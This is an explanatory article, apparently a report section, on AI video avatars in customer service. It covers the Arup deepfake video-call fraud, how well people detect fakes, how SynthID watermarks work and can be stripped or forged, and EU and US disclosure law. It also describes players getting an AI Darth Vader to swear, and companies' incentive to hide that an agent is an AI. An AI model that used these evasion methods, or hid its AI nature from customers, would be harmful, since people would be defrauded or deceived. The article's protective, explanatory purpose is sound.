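Actors have also had to consider what a replica might say. In May 2025 the video game *Fortnite* added a Darth Vader that could talk with players in a copy of the late James Earl Jones's voice. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, generated the replies, and software from ElevenLabs generated the voice. Jones's family had agreed, but players soon got the character to swear, and the game's developer had to fix it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint, arguing that the company had replaced union performers' work without bargaining over it.

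Ana's avatar could embarrass her in the same way, or tell a guest something false in her voice. She can't approve each sentence in advance, because the model generates them during the call. Her contract could instead limit the avatar to certain tasks, ban political or sexual content, and let her suspend it if it breaks those rules. It should also give an end date and say what happens if she leaves, because settling this later is risky if she is leaving for a competitor.

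### The HK$200 million video call

The best-known fraud involving fake faces on a video call happened in early 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in the UK, asking for a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious at first, but after a video call in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues seemed to be present, made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million).

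Everyone else on the call was fake. Hong Kong police said the criminals had prepared the video in advance using publicly available footage, and that the fake colleagues gave instructions but didn't have a real conversation. An unexpected question might have exposed them, but that test is less useful now that software can animate a face and answer questions live.

Most controls on Live Avatar would have done little to prevent a similar fraud:

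| Control | Would it have helped? |
| --- | --- |
| Google's approval for custom avatars | Only if the criminals needed Google's tool. They could use other software. |
| A ban on deceptive impersonation | Hardly. People stealing millions are unlikely to be put off by terms of service. |
| A signed release from the real executive | No. The criminals wouldn't ask for one. |
| Recording random numbers before making an avatar | It would make public footage harder to use, but only in software that requires it. |
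| Calling the executive back on a known number | Very probably, if the employee found the number independently. |
| A second person who separately verifies large payments | Probably, unless the criminals fooled that person too. |

Google's approval still makes a polished and convenient tool harder for criminals to get, but it only works if approved companies protect their accounts. If a criminal stole a hotel's login, they might be able to run a session with someone else's photo and voice, and Google would see an approved customer. The hotel should limit which employees and programs can change the avatar, and log every change.

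A caller could also use a cloned voice to pose as a guest and ask the hotel's agent to change the email address on a booking, so the agent shouldn't accept a familiar voice or face as proof of identity. It could have the hotel's software send a one-time code to the phone number already on the booking, and make the change only after the caller reads the code back. A criminal could still trick the guest into revealing the code, so for expensive bookings the hotel should also notify the guest at the old email address and wait before letting anyone cancel for a refund.

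## How can customers tell that they are talking to an AI?

Customers can be most confident that they are talking to an AI if the company tells them. Google adds its SynthID watermark to Live Avatar's audio and video, but only software can detect it, so a customer would have to record the call and upload the file to check. Looking and listening closely doesn't help much, because people are poor at recognizing generated faces and voices.

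A notice, such as "You're talking to an AI assistant", helps the customer during the call. Someone who finds a recording later may need a watermark, because the notice could have been cropped out.

### Can people recognize a generated face or voice?

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues, combined results from 56 papers. People answered correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored 62% on audio, 57% on video and 53% on still images, but none of these results was clearly better than chance.

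Some AI-generated faces look more real than real faces. In a 2025 experiment by Katie Gray and colleagues, people with ordinary face-recognition skills identified only 31% of generated faces as fake. Five minutes of training on common flaws, such as odd hairlines or the wrong number of teeth, raised this to 51%. Even people with exceptional skills identified only 41% without training and 64% with it.

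AI voices are also difficult to recognize. In 2025, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported that listeners identified generated voices as AI only about 60% of the time. Nadine Lavan and colleagues found the same year that people judged 58% of cloned voices to be human, close to the 62% for real recordings. The figure was 41% for generated voices that weren't copied from a particular person. An avatar with an employee's copied voice may therefore be harder to recognize as AI than one with a ready-made voice.

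These experiments used pictures and short clips made with other software, so they don't measure how many people Live Avatar would fool. A live call offers extra clues, such as long pauses or a face that slowly changes, but these will become rarer as the technology improves.

A customer can also ask, "Are you a real person?" The answer depends partly on the company's instructions to the model, so developers should check that the agent answers truthfully in every language it supports.

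### How the watermark works

SynthID uses two neural networks. An encoder makes tiny changes to a picture, and a decoder looks for the pattern those changes leave. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how Google DeepMind trains the pair for images. In simplified form, the training tries to minimize the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)

while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

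Here x is the original picture, f is the encoder, g is the decoder and τ is a random edit, such as cropping or compression. The penalty ℓ is high when the decoder gives the wrong answer. The first term penalizes missed watermarks and the second penalizes false alarms. The last line limits how different the marked picture can look from the original.

Because the training includes edits, the encoder learns patterns that survive them. A stronger pattern would be easier to detect but also easier to see. To check that the watermark was invisible, the researchers put marked and unmarked pictures side by side and asked one another which was which. They aimed for a success rate between 40% and 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

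Google watermarks video by marking the pixels of every frame, according to Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024). It watermarks audio by changing the sound's frequency components. Google DeepMind applies this watermark to all audio from its voice models.

Watermarking after generation takes time, which could be a problem for an avatar that already responds slowly. Gowal and colleagues aim to add less than 10% to the generation time. They say that audio and video systems can do much of the watermarking while they are still generating the answer.

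### Missed watermarks and false alarms

The decoder gives each file a score, and the software reports a watermark if the score is above a threshold. With a higher threshold, the software raises fewer false alarms but misses more real watermarks.

Gowal and colleagues set the detection threshold so that 0.1% of unmarked pictures would cause a false alarm. They tested the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners on 10,000 photographs, using 30 kinds of edits. It detected 99.98% of the watermarks after edits of random strength and 99.72% after the strongest edits. The next-best system detected 83.37% after those strongest edits.

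Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% matters when few files are watermarked. Suppose a website scans a million pictures, of which 1,000 carry the watermark. The detector finds almost all 1,000, but it also flags 999 of the 999,000 unmarked pictures, so about half of its warnings are wrong. If half of the million pictures carried the watermark, only 500 of about 500,000 warnings would be wrong.

A ten-second video clip at 24 frames per second has 240 frames. If the detector checked each frame separately at the same error rate, and the errors were independent, an unmarked clip would have a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. The software therefore needs to combine evidence from many frames or use a stricter threshold for each one.

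These examples are based on the image test, not on measurements of Live Avatar. Google's public detector has no published accuracy rates, although Google acknowledges in the detector's FAQ that false alarms can happen in very rare cases.

### What can damage the watermark?

The watermark is part of the picture and sound, so it can survive a screenshot or other change that removes a file's metadata (the attached information about who made it and how). According to a second-hand summary, StreamingMeme's *Google DeepMind expands SynthID to audio, text, images, and video*, Google says the watermark also survives cropping, filters, frame-rate changes and MP3 compression.

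Whether the watermark survives depends on how severely the video is altered. In Gowal and colleagues' test on images, combinations of edits were the hardest category, with detection falling to 98.06% at the strongest settings. Filming a laptop screen with a phone tilts the picture, changes the colours, adds glare and compresses the video again, all at once. Streaming over a weak connection can also remove fine detail. There are no published detection rates for Live Avatar under these conditions, so the image results are only a rough guide.

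A company that also uses its agent's voice on the phone should separately test whether the watermark is still there at the other end of the call. A traditional phone line removes high frequencies, and a speakerphone adds echoes and room noise.

Deliberate attacks are harder to resist than accidental damage. Someone could use another AI model to redraw each frame, which might remove the watermark. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible, so they try to make attacks difficult. Limiting access to the detector helps, because an attacker who can check thousands of slightly altered files can learn which changes defeat it.

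An attacker could also try to add the watermark to a genuine video. If a bank executive said something embarrassing on camera, a forged watermark could make the recording look fake. Google therefore designs each watermark to depend on the picture it marks, which makes it harder to copy to another picture.

### Can a customer check during the call?

Customers cannot check a live call with Google's public tools, which accept only uploaded files. Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone in early October 2026, after a trial with journalists and researchers. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the site accepts common video and audio formats and shows which parts of a recording carry the watermark. The site deletes the file after the check but keeps a fingerprint of it for 24 hours. The terms ban automated bulk checks.

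Simons (2026) points out in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that users have to log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account to use the tool. That is an odd barrier for a tool meant to help the public.

The Gemini app can also check files, but only for content from Google's own AI. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* lists limits of 90 seconds per video and about five minutes of video a day. A customer with a recording of a ten-minute avatar call couldn't check all the video in one day. The soundtrack would be easier to check, because audio files can be up to an hour long. Google checks the soundtrack and the picture separately, which could reveal a generated voice added to real footage.

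Companies may eventually be able to automate such checks. InfoQ (2026) reported in May that organizations could register for early access to a detection interface for developers. The interface would let a bank check recordings that customers send with complaints, but that doesn't mean it works on live calls.

A positive result from the public SynthID detector is much more informative than a negative one. The detector recognizes watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says that Apple will join soon. If the detector finds nothing, the face could still come from AI software that doesn't use SynthID, or the recording could be too damaged for the detector to find the watermark.

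A positive result from the detector doesn't show that the agent belongs to the customer's bank. A criminal could use Google's AI to make a fake bank employee, and the detector would correctly report that Google's AI was involved. A customer who receives an unexpected video call should hang up and contact the bank through its official app.

### How disclosure affects sales

Companies have a financial reason not to tell customers they are talking to an AI. In *Machines versus Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from either a voice bot or a human. When the bot didn't disclose that it was a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that the caller was a bot reduced purchases by more than 79.7%.

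The bot was equally capable whether or not customers knew it was a bot, but those who knew considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The drop was smaller when the company revealed the bot later in the process, and among customers with more experience of AI.

The experiment probably overstates the effect on customer service. The customers hadn't asked for a call and could easily say no, whereas someone who contacts a bank about a blocked card needs an answer. Far more people have also used AI now than in 2019. But a bank that uses its service agent to offer loans would be closer to the experiment.

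More recent studies suggest that AI labels still affect people's opinions. In nine experiments published in 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues showed 6,282 participants supportive replies written by AI. Participants found the replies more empathetic when they believed a human had written them. The company would therefore have a reason to hide the AI even on a complaint call, where it has nothing to sell.

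Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported a similar problem in 2025. Across 13 experiments, people trusted individuals and organizations less if they admitted using AI in their work, but trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. These experiments weren't about avatars, but the result suggests that a company may lose more trust if its undisclosed AI use is exposed than if it tells customers itself.

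### Why companies should disclose it anyway

The main reason to tell customers they are talking to an AI is that they may want to act differently if they know. They might double-check a fee, avoid sharing a medical detail or ask for a human. Concealing that the avatar is an AI takes those choices away. If 159 of 200 buyers would have declined had they known, the company can't fairly say that they didn't care.

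Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to customers' perceptions, not to poor performance by the bot, so disclosure might put people off an offer that would have been good for them. To address this reasonable objection without misleading anyone, a company could show evidence that its agent gives accurate advice or let customers finish the purchase with a human.

Disclosure can also make the conversation go better. A customer who knows the figure is an avatar may understand that nodding isn't enough and say "yes" aloud. An explicit warning can keep expectations realistic, as Crolic and colleagues found with angry customers.

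Voluntary disclosure leaves honest companies at a disadvantage. If one bank tells customers they are talking to an AI and loses sales while a rival stays silent, the first bank will be tempted to stop telling them. A law that applies to both removes much of that temptation, as long as regulators enforce it.

### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). It divides the duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or puts one into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system. Suppose a bank builds a Live Avatar agent called Mia:

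| Duty | Responsible | What it means for Mia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inform people that they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious | Provider | The bank probably has to give the notice. |
| Mark generated audio and video so that software can detect it | Provider | Google adds SynthID, and the bank should avoid damaging it. |
| Inform people when a system infers their emotions from their face or voice | Deployer | The bank has to tell customers if Mia does this. |
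| Disclose deepfakes | Deployer | The bank needs a label if Mia resembles a real employee. |

The bank is clearly a deployer and probably also a provider, because it combines Google's model with its own instructions and tools and offers the result under its own name. If the bank instead bought a finished agent that a supplier sold under the supplier's name, the supplier would be the provider and would have to build in the notice.

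The bank shouldn't rely on the exception for obvious AI. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes that exception as limited in the European Commission's guidelines. The bank would find it especially hard to argue that a realistic talking face is obviously artificial, because people are so bad at recognizing artificial faces.

The Commission takes a strict view of what counts as a deepfake, according to Mishcon de Reya. An avatar based on a real employee is the clearest case, and it needs a label for customers even if the employee has consented. A preset face that doesn't resemble a real person may fall outside the definition, but labelling it too would be safer and take almost no effort.

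Gemini 3.8 Live adjusts its replies to the speaker's tone, but it is unclear whether that alone counts as emotion recognition under the Act. If the bank used callers' voices to classify them as angry or anxious, the duty would probably apply.

The 2026 amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Those rules will matter if Mia assesses customers' creditworthiness, which the Act treats as high-risk. The amendment did not postpone the duty to tell customers that Mia is an AI.

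Sidley, another law firm, reported that the provisional deal from May extended the watermarking deadline to 2 December for systems on the market before 2 August 2026. Google released Gemini 3.8 Live in September, too late to qualify.

The European Commission approved the text of its guidelines on 20 July, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) says they would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages. The duties in the Act did not depend on this adoption.

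Google has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking AI content (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) reports that the Commission considers the code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Google's signature doesn't cover the bank's own duty to inform customers.

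According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, the maximum fine for breaking the rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with €1 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €30 million.

### What US states require

California's bot law, in force since 2019, is narrower than the EU rule. It bans using a bot online to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. A company is not liable under the law if it clearly and conspicuously discloses that the customer is talking to a bot. The law probably applies if Mia offers a credit card while pretending to be human, but it may not if Mia only tells a customer when the branch closes.

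The California AI Transparency Act deals with watermarks. It has applied since 2 August 2026 to companies whose publicly accessible generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They have to:

- put a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio, which identifies the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation
- give users the option of adding a visible label
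- offer a free detection tool.

These duties fall mainly on AI developers such as Google. It is unclear whether, for the user threshold, Live Avatar counts as part of a larger Gemini system or as a separate business product. If the law covers Live Avatar, Google must require the bank by contract to keep the system's ability to add hidden disclosures. If Google learns that the bank has removed that ability, it must revoke the bank's licence within 96 hours.

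The California law requires the hidden mark to provide more information than "Google AI made this", so a positive result from a SynthID detector doesn't prove compliance. The mark could link to a web page with the details rather than contain them.

California also has a companion chatbot law that requires a notice when a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. But the law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it should not apply to Mia.

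Other states have different rules. Maine requires businesses to disclose a chatbot that consumers could reasonably mistake for a human, even if the business didn't intend to deceive them. In Utah, a company generally has to say that its agent is an AI if a customer clearly asks. New York requires a disclosure in many advertisements with AI-generated performers, which could apply if the bank puts Mia in a commercial.

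### Mia in Germany and California

The simplest approach is to give every customer the same protection as German customers. Before the call starts, the page could show "Mia is an AI assistant. Her face and voice are computer-generated." Mia could then introduce herself as the bank's AI assistant in the customer's language. The EU rule requires the bank to tell customers no later than the first interaction, so it can't reduce the effect on sales by waiting until a customer has agreed to a loan.

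The notice has to be accessible, so it's a good idea to provide it in both text and speech. A deaf customer can't hear Mia's introduction, and a blind customer may miss a label beside her face. The bank should also keep the label on screen throughout the call, so that someone who joins halfway through can see it. The bank should change the label if a human takes over.

In California, the same notice would protect the bank under the bot law when Mia sells something. The bank also wouldn't have to judge whether each conversation has turned from service into sales, as it may when a customer asks about a fee and is then offered a different account.

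Since June 2026, EU rules have also given German customers who buy financial products online the right to speak to a human before agreeing to a contract, if the bank uses tools such as chatbots to explain it. A notice that Mia is an AI should therefore come with an easy way to reach an employee.

The bank should test the watermark separately. It could record a call on a customer's phone, after the bank's own compression and streaming, and upload the recording to the SynthID Detector. If the detector finds the watermark in Google's original output but not in the recording, the bank's software or the recording process has probably damaged it.

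Saying "I'm an AI assistant" takes about two seconds. At Google's prices for the voice and face, this would add about 1.3 cents to the cost of each call, or $1,300 for 100,000 calls.
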